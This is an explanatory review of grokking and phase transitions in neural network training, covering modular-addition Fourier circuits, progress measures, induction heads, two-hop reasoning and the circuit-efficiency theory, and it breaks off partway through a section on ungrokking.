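# Grokking and phase transitions in training as evidence about how mechanisms form

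## Circuits, checkpoints and two sudden changes in training

Grokking is late generalisation in a neural network. The network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on examples outside the training set only after much more training. In research on training, a phase transition, a term borrowed from physics, is a large qualitative change in a network's behaviour or internals within a short stretch of training. Both interest researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, because they show when a network learned something. If an ability appears at a recognisable moment, researchers can compare the network just before and just after that moment and look for the parts that changed.

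### Weights, loss and the parts of a transformer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. At each training step, a procedure called the optimiser computes the network's error on some examples, expressed as a number called the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. In a network that predicts symbols, the loss falls as the network gives more probability to the right answer, so it can keep falling after every top guess is correct and accuracy, the share of correct answers, can no longer rise.

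Training loss is the loss on the examples used to update the network, and test loss (called validation loss in some papers) is the loss on examples held back from training. A network that has only memorised its training examples has a low training loss but a high test loss, while one that has generalised has a low loss on both. Weight decay pushes the weights toward zero during training. The random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

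Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through a shared channel, the residual stream. At each token's position, the stream starts as that token's vector. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

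Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers do the adding. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. One set of weights determines which positions it draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. Several heads work in parallel in a layer, and each adds its own output to the sum. An MLP layer transforms the information already at each position separately. Because the outputs are added together, researchers can easily delete or replace a single head's output, leave the rest of the network running, and see what depends on it. This is called ablation.

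A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it more formally as part of the graph of a model's computation, where the nodes are components or learned features and the edges are the flow of information between them. The mechanism of a behaviour is the algorithm the model uses to compute it, together with the components that carry out that algorithm. A claimed circuit has to be both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. It is necessary if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the circuit runs as normal and everything outside it receives activations (internal values) from a corrupted input. Few circuits pass both tests cleanly. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in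 a behaviour.

### Grokking on a division table

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap round to 0, and *x*/*y* means the number that gives *x* when multiplied by *y*. They trained the model on a random half of the table's 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4, or that the symbols were numbers at all. The model had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

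Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half of the table barely rose until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues switched weight decay off for this demonstration and allowed a million training steps to show how late generalisation can begin.

Practitioners were used to seeing small gains in accuracy after the loss on held-out data had stopped improving. In the division run, that loss instead rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then fell. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 100,000 would have seen a network that had only memorised its training data.

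Even on these tables, the effect was typical only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise within the allotted steps. With more data, the training and test curves ran close together. Near that minimum, removing a little data slowed generalisation considerably. For a table that combines rearrangements of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, taking away another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. On one polynomial, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks memorised the training set but never generalised, with up to 95% of the table to learn from, so a long plateau does not by itself mean that generalisation will follow.

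The word "sudden" can also mislead here. In the division run, accuracy on unseen entries certainly rose late, but the rise lasted from roughly step 100,000 to nearly step 1,000,000, which is most of the run. It looks abrupt on a logarithmic axis, where each factor of ten takes up the same width.

The delay in grokking does not require a transformer or a circuit either. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks where it had first appeared. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, statistical models with no layers or heads that could form a circuit. A delayed curve is therefore a reason to look inside a network, but not evidence of what is there. As of 2026, Barez and colleagues describe grokking as almost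 exclusively a phenomenon of closed domains such as modular arithmetic, with conceptually similar behaviour in general-purpose language models. They add that no study has shown that the quantitative conclusions carry over to large-scale language-model training, which differs in dataset size, weight decay and number of passes over the data.

### An induction head

The other standard example comes from language models. In the sequence A B C A B, where the letters stand for any tokens, an induction head at the second B attends to C, the token that followed the first B, and raises the probability that C comes next. It finds C because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already recorded at C's position that the preceding token was B.

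The rule works for random tokens as well as for familiar phrases, so it cannot be a stored list of common sequences. It is also a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its input to predict better without any change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that, in language models with more than one layer, these heads form early in training, during the same narrow window when in-context learning improves sharply.

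### What a series of checkpoints adds

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Most interpretability research studies the final checkpoint. Researchers can learn from it what a component does in the finished model, but not when the component began doing it or whether something else did the job before.

A series of checkpoints shows the order in which structures and abilities appear during training. This order rules out some causal explanations, because a structure that appears only after an ability cannot be what first produced that ability. Researchers can also run experiments by restarting training from a checkpoint several times, changing a single factor in each continuation, and comparing the resulting models. Public collections of checkpoints let researchers who could not afford the original training runs do this work. One example is Pythia, a family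 of language models trained on a public body of text and released with their intermediate checkpoints.

Researchers can't see what happens between two saved checkpoints, so widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look like a jump. Barez and colleagues also point out that a network's internal coordinates shift as it trains, and that a probe (a small classifier that reads some property off a model's activations) loses accuracy when researchers fit it at one checkpoint and apply it at another. A weak probe result at an early checkpoint may therefore mean that the structure is absent, or only that it lies in a different direction.

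### Loss, behaviour and mechanism

During training, a model's loss, behaviour and internal mechanism can each change suddenly or gradually, independently of the others.

A language model's overall loss averages over so many predictions that a single ability can appear abruptly without visibly changing it. If many abilities appear at different times, their separate jumps can even add up to a smooth curve. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that abilities formed gradually, though a bump is a sign that many predictions changed at once.

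A model's behaviour can change suddenly even when the mechanism behind it forms gradually. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed this for modular addition in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They divided training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, and found that the generalising circuit was already growing while test accuracy was still low. They tracked the circuit's growth with progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly as a mechanism forms, before the behaviour changes.

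In other cases the internal change is also abrupt, and it comes first. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, a language model that fills in masked words and whose attention heads can draw on both earlier and later positions. Two transitions occurred during one steep drop in the loss. First, attention heads that focus on words grammatically related to the current one appeared abruptly. Shortly afterwards, when this attention pattern had already levelled off, the model's scores on a grammar test began to rise sharply.

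Some jumps come from the yardstick. Suppose a task demands ten correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right independently with probability *p*. As *p* creeps from 0.80 to 0.95, the chance of a fully correct answer, *p*¹⁰, goes from about 11% to about 60%. Continuous measures guard against this, and Chen and colleagues found that their transitions remained when they used them. They located each break by a formula, as the time *t* at which the slope of a score *f* increases most:

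[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

Here Δ is a chosen number of training steps. The formula can be used to put two events in order. It also returns a point of greatest bend when the whole curve is gentle, so we still have to judge from the bend's size and width whether it counts as a phase transition.

### Kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to gather that a mechanism causes a behaviour is that the two appear at the same time in training. This evidence is stronger when the pattern repeats across models, and Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers. They acknowledged its weaknesses. They had only 15 points in time for their large models, so two events could easily fall into the same interval. A more serious concern is that the mechanism and the behaviour could share a cause. The model may acquire a general ability to combine the work of several layers during that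 interval, which then produces both induction heads and other useful mechanisms.

Ablation at a checkpoint is causal evidence, and Olsson and colleagues rated it their strongest evidence where they could do it. If removing a head damages the behaviour, the model depends on the head at that checkpoint, but the head's arrival did not necessarily produce the behaviour. Even the evidence of dependence can mislead. Chen and colleagues argue that a component may look essential only because it has become entangled with the rest of the network. Conversely, a model with redundant pathways may still show the behaviour after losing a component that normally produces it.

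Finding out what a behaviour needs in order to develop requires intervening in training. Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised attention to grammatical neighbours. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training, to see how the rest of the circuit formed. These are the most direct tests available of what a mechanism needs first. However, blocking one mechanism may lead the network to learn another, as happened in BERT when suppressing the grammatical heads brought forward a competing strategy. A behaviour that still develops under such a block can therefore develop without the mechanism, but it may still have relied on that mechanism in the ordinary run.

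Comparing seeds helps separate what the training setup reliably produces from the accidents of one run. The samples are small because each seed requires a full training run. Nanda and colleagues plotted grokking over five seeds, and Chen and colleagues had three for BERT. Results across seeds can also differ from those within a run. In each BERT run, the grammatical heads appeared shortly before grammatical ability, yet across seeds the strength of the attention pattern did not correlate with the models' capabilities. This fits poorly with the simple view that more structure means more ability, and it was part of the reason the team went on to intervene. Even when seeds agree, the agreement may be due to the architecture or the dataset they share, and changing only the seed cannot show which.

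Researchers use these tools to study three questions about how mechanisms form. The first is how suddenly they form, with the loss, the behaviour and the internals each measured separately. The second is which parts of a circuit must exist before others can form, and which abilities must develop before others. The third is whether separate runs converge, which bears on universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which networks learn the same algorithm but may encode it differently, from a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. Under either version, two runs could assemble the same algorithm in different orders, and researchers could detect this only by examining the checkpoints.

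## Modular addition: tracing a known circuit back through training

Researchers need to know what a finished circuit does before they can trace it back through checkpoints. The clearest case is a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm in its trained weights, then measured how much the network used that algorithm at each point in training.

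The network receives three tokens, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, where *a* and *b* run from 0 to 112. At the position of the equals sign, it produces a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers, and its prediction is the answer with the highest logit. It has a single layer, with four attention heads followed by an MLP of 512 neurons. The team trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Every update used the whole training set, so one epoch (one pass through the training data) was also one training step. They trained for 40,000 epochs with weight decay set to 1. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

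### Addition as rotation

Addition modulo 113 can be done by rotation on a clock face with 113 marks. The number *a* is a turn of *a* marks from the top, an angle of *wa*, where *w* = 2π/113. A turn of *a* marks followed by a turn of *b* marks is a turn of *a* + *b* marks, and the wrap-around is automatic because a turn of 113 marks ends where it began. At frequency *k*, each unit is a turn of *k* marks instead of one, so *w* becomes 2π*k*/113. The wrap-around still works for any whole number *k*, because 113 such steps make exactly *k* full turns.

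A cosine and a sine together specify a position on the circle. The embedding, the set of weights that turns each token into a vector, works as a lookup table that supplies cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for the first number and cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*) for the second.

The network next has to get from these four values to the position of the sum. The rule for this follows from complex numbers. Write the position of *a* as cos(*wa*) + *i* sin(*wa*), where *i*² = −1. Multiplying two such numbers adds their angles:

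[cos(*wa*) + *i* sin(*wa*)] × [cos(*wb*) + *i* sin(*wb*)] = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) + *i* sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))

Multiplying out the left side and matching the terms without *i* and the terms with *i* gives

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

(The first line in the published paper mistakenly prints cos(*wa*) twice.) The network therefore needs products of its inputs, which the attention heads and the MLP compute. An attention head is well suited to this because it multiplies the strength of its attention to a token by the content it copies from that token.

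To score a candidate answer *c*, the network turns back by *c*. If *c* is correct, this ends at the top of the clock, where the cosine has its maximum value of 1. The same identity, with a turn in the opposite direction, gives

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)

Each logit belongs to one fixed *c*, so cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants the output weights can store. The last step therefore only needs a weighted sum of two values the network has already computed.

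An example with a smaller modulus, 7, shows why one frequency is not enough. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the sum is 8, which wraps round to 1. The table gives cos(*w*(8−*c*)) for each candidate answer *c*.

| Candidate *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
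| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, 1, but the neighbouring answers 0 and 2 each score 0.62. When the network adds all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, because the waves peak together only at the right answer and cancel elsewhere.

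There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, and the network needs only a handful to identify the correct answer. With frequency 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1, but an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. Frequency 35 gives that same wrong answer −0.990, so adding the two waves brings its total to about 0.01, compared with 2 for the correct answer.

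### Evidence that the network computes this way

Nanda and colleagues call the algorithm Fourier multiplication, after the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. They applied the transform to the embedding and found that only six of the 56 frequencies had a substantial size. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of those six, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

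Waves in the weights could have some other cause, so the team also checked the intermediate values. The weights from the MLP to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with a remainder below 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each direction, a single term, cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) or sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)), explained 93–98% of the variance in the MLP's activations. The final step of the derivation requires these values at this point in the network. A weighted sum of five waves of the form cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

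The account also fits most individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explained over 85% of the variance. Two of the four attention heads each computed such products at one frequency. The other two appeared to amplify the key frequencies, perhaps because weight decay keeps the embedding small.

The ablations provide the causal evidence. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. When the team removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%.

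That last result suggests that the description of the algorithm includes everything the network needs. If it had missed anything, deleting the parts it doesn't cover should have raised the loss. The size of the improvement matters less, because the network was already answering correctly and the loss only fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 0.7 × 10⁻⁷.

### Following the circuit through the checkpoints

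The ablations also work on a partly trained network, so the team turned them into two progress measures. Both start by splitting the logits into waves in *a* and *b*.

*Restricted loss* is the loss when the network is limited to the key frequencies. The calculation keeps a constant and the cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) waves at those frequencies, and sets the rest to zero. A low value means the circuit could solve the task by itself.

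*Excluded loss* is the reverse measure, the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over all frequencies, so removing the five key ones should raise the loss only slightly in a network that has just memorised, and much more in one that relies on Fourier multiplication.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
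|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat, high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary curves stayed flat while the two new ones moved. The rise in excluded loss shows that the network was changing how it produced the same correct answers. At epoch 1,400 it could answer its training pairs without the key frequencies, but over the following epochs it came to need those frequencies for the same pairs.

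Test accuracy stayed low during this time because the memorised answers were still in the weights, where they favour the right answer on training pairs but add noise on unseen ones. Suppose the circuit scores the right answer 2 points above all others on an unseen pair, but leftover memorisation raises one wrong answer by 5, so the model gets it wrong. If the circuit's lead later grows to 4 and the noise shrinks to 3, the model gets it right. The guess flips at one moment even though both parts change gradually. Many guesses flip close together because the noise shrinks for all pairs during the same stretch of training.

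The team tested this explanation by removing the noise from half-trained networks, keeping only the key frequencies. Accuracy improved, so the networks contained a usable general solution before it was visible in their outputs. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup, and the team concluded that weight decay was removing the memorised solution in favour of one with smaller weights.

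These curves also count against Beren Millidge's earlier suggestion that the optimiser moves at random among weights that fit the training set until it reaches a solution that generalises. A random search would not make steady progress towards that solution before reaching it.

### How far the result repeats

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more seeds. All four networks learned Fourier multiplication, each with its own three or four key frequencies, and went through the same phases. Memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400 in every run, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs. The algorithm also appeared in networks with two layers, with other moduli and with other amounts of training data. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised without a delay. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a pressure toward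 simpler solutions), the networks never grokked, and in the run that the team plotted, the excluded loss did not rise either. This control shows that excluded loss does not simply rise with training time.

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, a separate team, Mehendale and Chopra (2026), trained the same kind of transformer on addition modulo 97 with 30 seeds, many more than the original five. Of these, 29 grokked within 25,000 steps. They define the onset of grokking as the first step with at least 95% test accuracy. On average, the restricted loss was halfway down about 1,970 steps before onset, and the excluded loss was halfway up about 1,030 steps before it.

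The phases were less cleanly separated in these runs. Average test accuracy had already reached 16% three thousand steps before the onset, when the restricted loss still had much further to fall. Nanda's team attributes the rise in excluded loss to circuit formation, while Mehendale and Chopra take it as a sign of cleanup, in which memorising components disappear. The order of events seems well supported, but the boundary at epoch 9,400 describes only one run.

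*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also divides training into one stage of memorisation and two of generalisation. In the original analysis, the network does not yet use its final frequencies during memorisation, but in this later one, all the frequencies in a neuron are already growing at different speeds. Together they form a distorted Fourier solution that overfits, which weight decay then makes sparser. If this is right, some of the circuit's components are present before the restricted loss can detect them, because that loss is low only when the frequencies work together.

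*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) examines 42 very small networks, each with about 12,000 weights, for each of two small moduli, 7 and 10. Outputs were periodic in the networks that generalised but not in those that memorised. The embeddings, however, lacked the clean set of frequencies found in the larger networks. How periodic an embedding was had almost no relation to whether the network generalised, so a researcher who looked only at the embeddings would have missed the circuit.

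### Hidden progress on sparse parities

Hidden progress can occur even without a memorised solution. Before the work on modular addition, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied sparse parity in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. The input is a string of *n* bits, of which only *k* matter, and the network is not told which. The answer is whether the number of ones among those *k* bits is odd or even. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of relevant bits, and someone who knows only two of the three can do no better than chance.

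A variety of networks learned the task, with a long flat stretch followed by an abrupt improvement. Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that the networks make gradual progress during the flat stretch. The average gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights, is slightly different for the bits that matter than for the rest. Each update therefore strengthens the correct bits a little, but the loss and error rate don't improve noticeably until the difference is large enough for the network to use. From the outside, this looks like blind search, and the number of steps is also consistent with one, since it grew roughly as *n* to a power proportional to *k*.

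Their analysis averages the gradient over all possible inputs, so there is no fixed training set to memorise. It therefore separates two features of grokking, the abrupt improvement and the gap between training and test performance. Nanda and colleagues separated them experimentally by training a small transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new random examples at every step. Training and test loss fell together, in several sudden drops that corresponded to different digits of the answer. When they limited the network to 700 examples, it still improved suddenly, but test loss now fell later than training loss, which is grokking.

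The evidence from parity is stronger than that from modular addition in one respect, since it includes a proof about why the progress happens, but it is also narrower, because the proof covers a task designed to be easy to analyse. The two studies support each other as examples of a general pattern, but neither replicates the other's measurements.

### The network gets simpler as it generalises

If cleanup removes memorised material, the weights should become simpler at about the time test accuracy rises. A weight matrix acts along independent directions, some strong and some weak. Its effective rank is a count of these directions in which weaker ones count for less, so a matrix with *k* equally strong directions and no others has an effective rank of *k*.

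Mehendale and Chopra tracked the effective rank of the weights that feed the MLP in their transformers. All 29 networks that grokked had memorised their training set within 250 steps, but the onset of grokking ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. The rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after the onset, whether the onset was early or late. It fell by about 60% in these networks, compared with 15–23% in networks that memorised but never generalised.

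The steepest fall comes after the onset, but the network comes to depend on fewer directions sooner. The pair also counted how many directions of each matrix they had to keep for the outputs to stay within 10% of their original values. Three thousand steps before the onset, the count was between 27 and 53, depending on the matrix. At the onset it was 11–17, and in the finished networks 8–13. Most of this narrowing happened while test accuracy and the excluded loss were both rising. The final count fits the algorithm, since these networks used about four frequencies and each needs a cosine and a sine, which makes about eight directions.

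Counting the directions needed to preserve accuracy, rather than outputs, can falsely suggest the same narrowing. In a simpler network with no attention heads, the outputs still depended on about 122 of the 128 directions after the onset, but the number needed to preserve test accuracy fell from about 110 to 65. That happened because the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer had grown, so more directions could be deleted before any guess changed.

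Simplification also seems to accompany grokking rather than cause it. When the pair forced the weights feeding the MLP to have a low rank from the start of training, grokking never began earlier on average than in a suitable control. A similar limit on the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. The same team confirmed the timing on 15 seeds trained after they had fixed their measure, but all of the tasks are modular arithmetic.

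### When an early signal is only weak evidence

A quantity that changes before test accuracy does may not reflect the circuit. For example, the first version of *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) claimed that neurons in a modular-addition network come to agree on a frequency well before grokking, and that this agreement causes and predicts grokking. The revised version withdraws both claims. The experiment behind the causal claim had changed weight decay, not the agreement itself. The revision also drops the modular-addition results, so they no longer count as evidence that such agreement precedes grokking.

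The revised experiments cover nine other tasks, with 20 seeds each. Three are multiplication modulo different primes, and six combine the elements of a finite group, such as the symmetries of a polygon. In all 179 runs that grokked, memorisation of the training set also came before grokking, on average by a wider margin than agreement between neurons did. Coming before grokking proves little, because almost anything that changes while a network fits its training data will do so.

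The same objection would apply to a falling restricted loss if that were the only evidence for circuit formation. The excluded loss is better evidence because it falls during memorisation and rises afterwards, so fitting the training data cannot explain the rise. It also did not rise in the run without weight decay.

Sivasankar's main positive result is that when a circuit appears depends on how one looks for it. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is equivalent to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and back to 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 3 by 5, we add their exponents, 1 and 5, to get 6, which wraps round to 0, and 3⁰ = 1. Listing the numbers by exponent reveals waves in the network's activations that the ordinary order scrambles.

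In all 60 multiplication networks, the measure crossed its threshold earlier when the numbers were listed in exponent order than in ordinary or random order. Only the order of the list differed, so any difference in timing came from how the networks were measured. Even untrained networks score higher in exponent order, which brings them closer to the threshold and explains part of the lead, but the result held in at least 16 of 20 networks at each prime after a correction for this. A flat signal can therefore mean that a circuit has not formed or that the researcher is looking for the wrong waves. Sivasankar reproduced the earlier results by rerunning the same code with the same seeds, but notes that this is not an independent replication.

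### Two-hop facts

Modular addition has a single exact algorithm, but most of what language models do is less tidy. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied grokking on factual reasoning. For example, a model that can combine the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to say when Barack's wife was born. The first step, or hop, leads from Barack to Michelle, the *bridge entity*, and the second from Michelle to 1964.

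Researchers invented a world of 2,000 entities with 20 random facts about each, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and many of the two-hop combinations. The model fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on unseen combinations had never exceeded 9.2%. After about 50 times as much training, that accuracy was close to 100%.

The team examined checkpoints with two tools to see what changed. The logit lens converts an internal activation directly into the model's vocabulary, showing which word it most resembles. Causal tracing replaces one activation with its value from a slightly different question and records how often the answer changes. The team applied both to 300 combinations from the training set. The model answered these correctly throughout, so, as with the excluded loss, any change had to be in how it computed the answer.

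In the finished model, the lower layers look up the first fact and place the bridge entity in the middle of the network, at layer 5, while carrying the second relation ("born in") forward. The upper layers then look up the second fact. The bridge entity was already readable at layer 5 when the model had just fitted the training data. During the long delay that followed, its influence on the answer grew from very weak to strong, and the second relation became more visible. The team concluded that the model had first memorised the combinations directly and then gradually built the second hop. This resembles modular addition, where a general route also developed while the model already answered the training examples correctly. The measurement is coarser, however, because causal tracing shows which activations matter but not the exact computation between them.

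The circuit also explains why the model failed to combine some facts. The researchers had kept 5% of the single facts out of all the training combinations, and even after 2 million steps, the model could not combine these facts with each other. It had learned each fact in the lower layers, but the second hop retrieves facts from the upper layers, and nothing in training had required a second copy there.

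A transformer that uses the same weights in several layers can do without a second copy. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such a model in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, using a similar set of invented facts, and it learned to combine the held-out ones. It fitted the training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, it learned to recover the right bridge entity for held-out facts. It learned to use that entity to reach the answer only later, and its performance was stable after 1 million steps. Here too, part of the mechanism was in place well before the behaviour appeared.

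The team argues that the model spends the long delay connecting rarely combined facts to a route it already has, rather than developing a new way of reasoning. On ordinary facts, the models followed the same route whether or not they had grokked, and the route appeared early. When the researchers added training combinations that used every held-out fact in both positions, the model reached the same route within 300,000 steps.

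In another experiment, the researchers supplied the extra combinations for the second position only. Accuracy on unseen questions again rose long after the model had fitted the training data, so the curve met the usual description of grokking. But the correct answers no longer came with a correct bridge entity in the middle layers. The researchers call this fake grokking. The logit lens could miss a bridge entity stored in an unfamiliar form, so we can't be certain it was absent, but the model was also worse at combining new facts with old ones, which also suggests that it was.

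Even the models with the expected circuit had not learned a fully general rule. After further training on 2,000 new facts, they could quickly use a new fact in the first hop. When the new fact belonged in the second hop, they found the bridge entity but failed to complete the answer. He and colleagues tested only models with shared weights, and they could try only a few ways of changing the data because each run can take over a million steps.

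### Explaining a jump is easier than predicting one

Calculating restricted and excluded loss requires knowing the finished circuit. The key frequencies come from the final weights and differ from seed to seed, so researchers can't calculate either measure in its original form during a new run. Choosing the frequencies afterwards also hides some of the training history. If a wave at another frequency began to form and then disappeared, the restricted loss calculation would remove it as noise.

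Nanda and colleagues also computed the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies in turn and took the highest value, which gave broadly similar curves. This version works without the final weights, but someone must still know in advance that the circuit will consist of waves, and that knowledge took the most work to obtain.

The measures also did not predict when test accuracy would jump. The team say they lack a general notion of a critical point that would let them forecast it. Other signals have done little better so far. In Sivasankar's nine tasks, the time at which neurons agreed had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the time of grokking (1 would mean a perfect match in order, and 0 no relation). Mehendale and Chopra tested a measure of how periodic the weights are. It rose before the onset in nearly every transformer that grokked, but it also rose in all seven that never did,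 so a rise did not show that a model would grok. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a predictor that does not depend on a particular set of waves, but interpreting its changes as the growth of a circuit still requires a separate probe for each kind of task.

Tracing a known circuit back through training also does not explain why training finds that circuit. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) makes this point about modular addition. Fourier features can solve the task, and ablations show that trained networks depend on them, but neither fact explains why gradient descent learns periodic features from a table of arbitrary symbols.

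## Why generalisation comes late: theories of grokking and their tests

A network that has memorised its training table already gets every training example right, so a theory of grokking has to explain why further training replaces this solution with a general one, and why the replacement takes so long. The most thoroughly tested explanation is that the general solution needs smaller weights but forms more slowly.

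### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, begin with two opposing pressures on a network that already has perfect training accuracy. One comes from the loss on the training data. For a single example, this loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(wrong logit − right logit))

where the sum runs over all the wrong answers. Every difference in the sum is negative, because the right answer has the highest logit. Multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 makes the differences more negative and lowers the loss. Larger weights usually give larger logits, so this pressure makes the weights grow.

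Weight decay has the opposite effect because it adds a penalty proportional to the squared parameter norm, which is the sum of the squared weights.

A circuit's efficiency is how large a logit it produces for a given parameter norm. Suppose a memorising circuit needs a norm of 40 to give the right answer a logit of 10, and a general circuit needs a norm of only 30. If the network shifts from the first circuit to the second, its logits on the training examples stay just as large while the penalty on its parameter norm falls. Training can therefore keep lowering the total loss after training accuracy has reached 100%, and test accuracy rises as a by-product.

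Efficiency explains why the network shifts from memorising to generalising, but the delay also requires the general circuit to form more slowly. Varma and colleagues used a simulation to check that these conditions are enough to produce grokking. Two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits. One gave correct answers everywhere, and the other gave correct answers on the training examples but confident wrong answers elsewhere. Training changed only how strongly each table contributed.

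When the general table was more efficient than the memorising table but strengthened more slowly, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the team made the general table less efficient than the memorising one, test loss never fell. When both tables strengthened at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss. However, the team set the difference in speed by hand, and they list why general circuits develop slowly in real networks as an open question.

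### The dataset size at which the costs cross

A memorising circuit has to store every new training example, so the norm it needs for a given logit should rise with the size of the training set. A general circuit already produces the correct output for new examples, so the norm it needs should stay the same. In the example above, the memorising circuit might need a norm of 20 for 500 training pairs and 40 for 2,000, while the general circuit needs 30 for either. At some size in between, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size, both circuits need the same norm.

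The network should grok when the training set is well above the critical size, and go on memorising when it is well below, because memorising is then more efficient. If the table is small, even the whole of it may be below the critical size. This is one possible reason why the networks of Power and colleagues never generalised on one polynomial, even when trained on almost the whole table.

The theory also implies that the critical size does not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Doubling the strength doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the same circuit still has the smaller penalty, although the time to grok may change.

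### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

To measure the efficiency of memorising and generalising circuits separately, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one kind. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To get networks that only memorised, they used random answers, which leave no general rule to learn. For networks that only generalised, they used large training sets and kept the networks in which the waves of the Fourier algorithm made up over 95% of the size of the logits.

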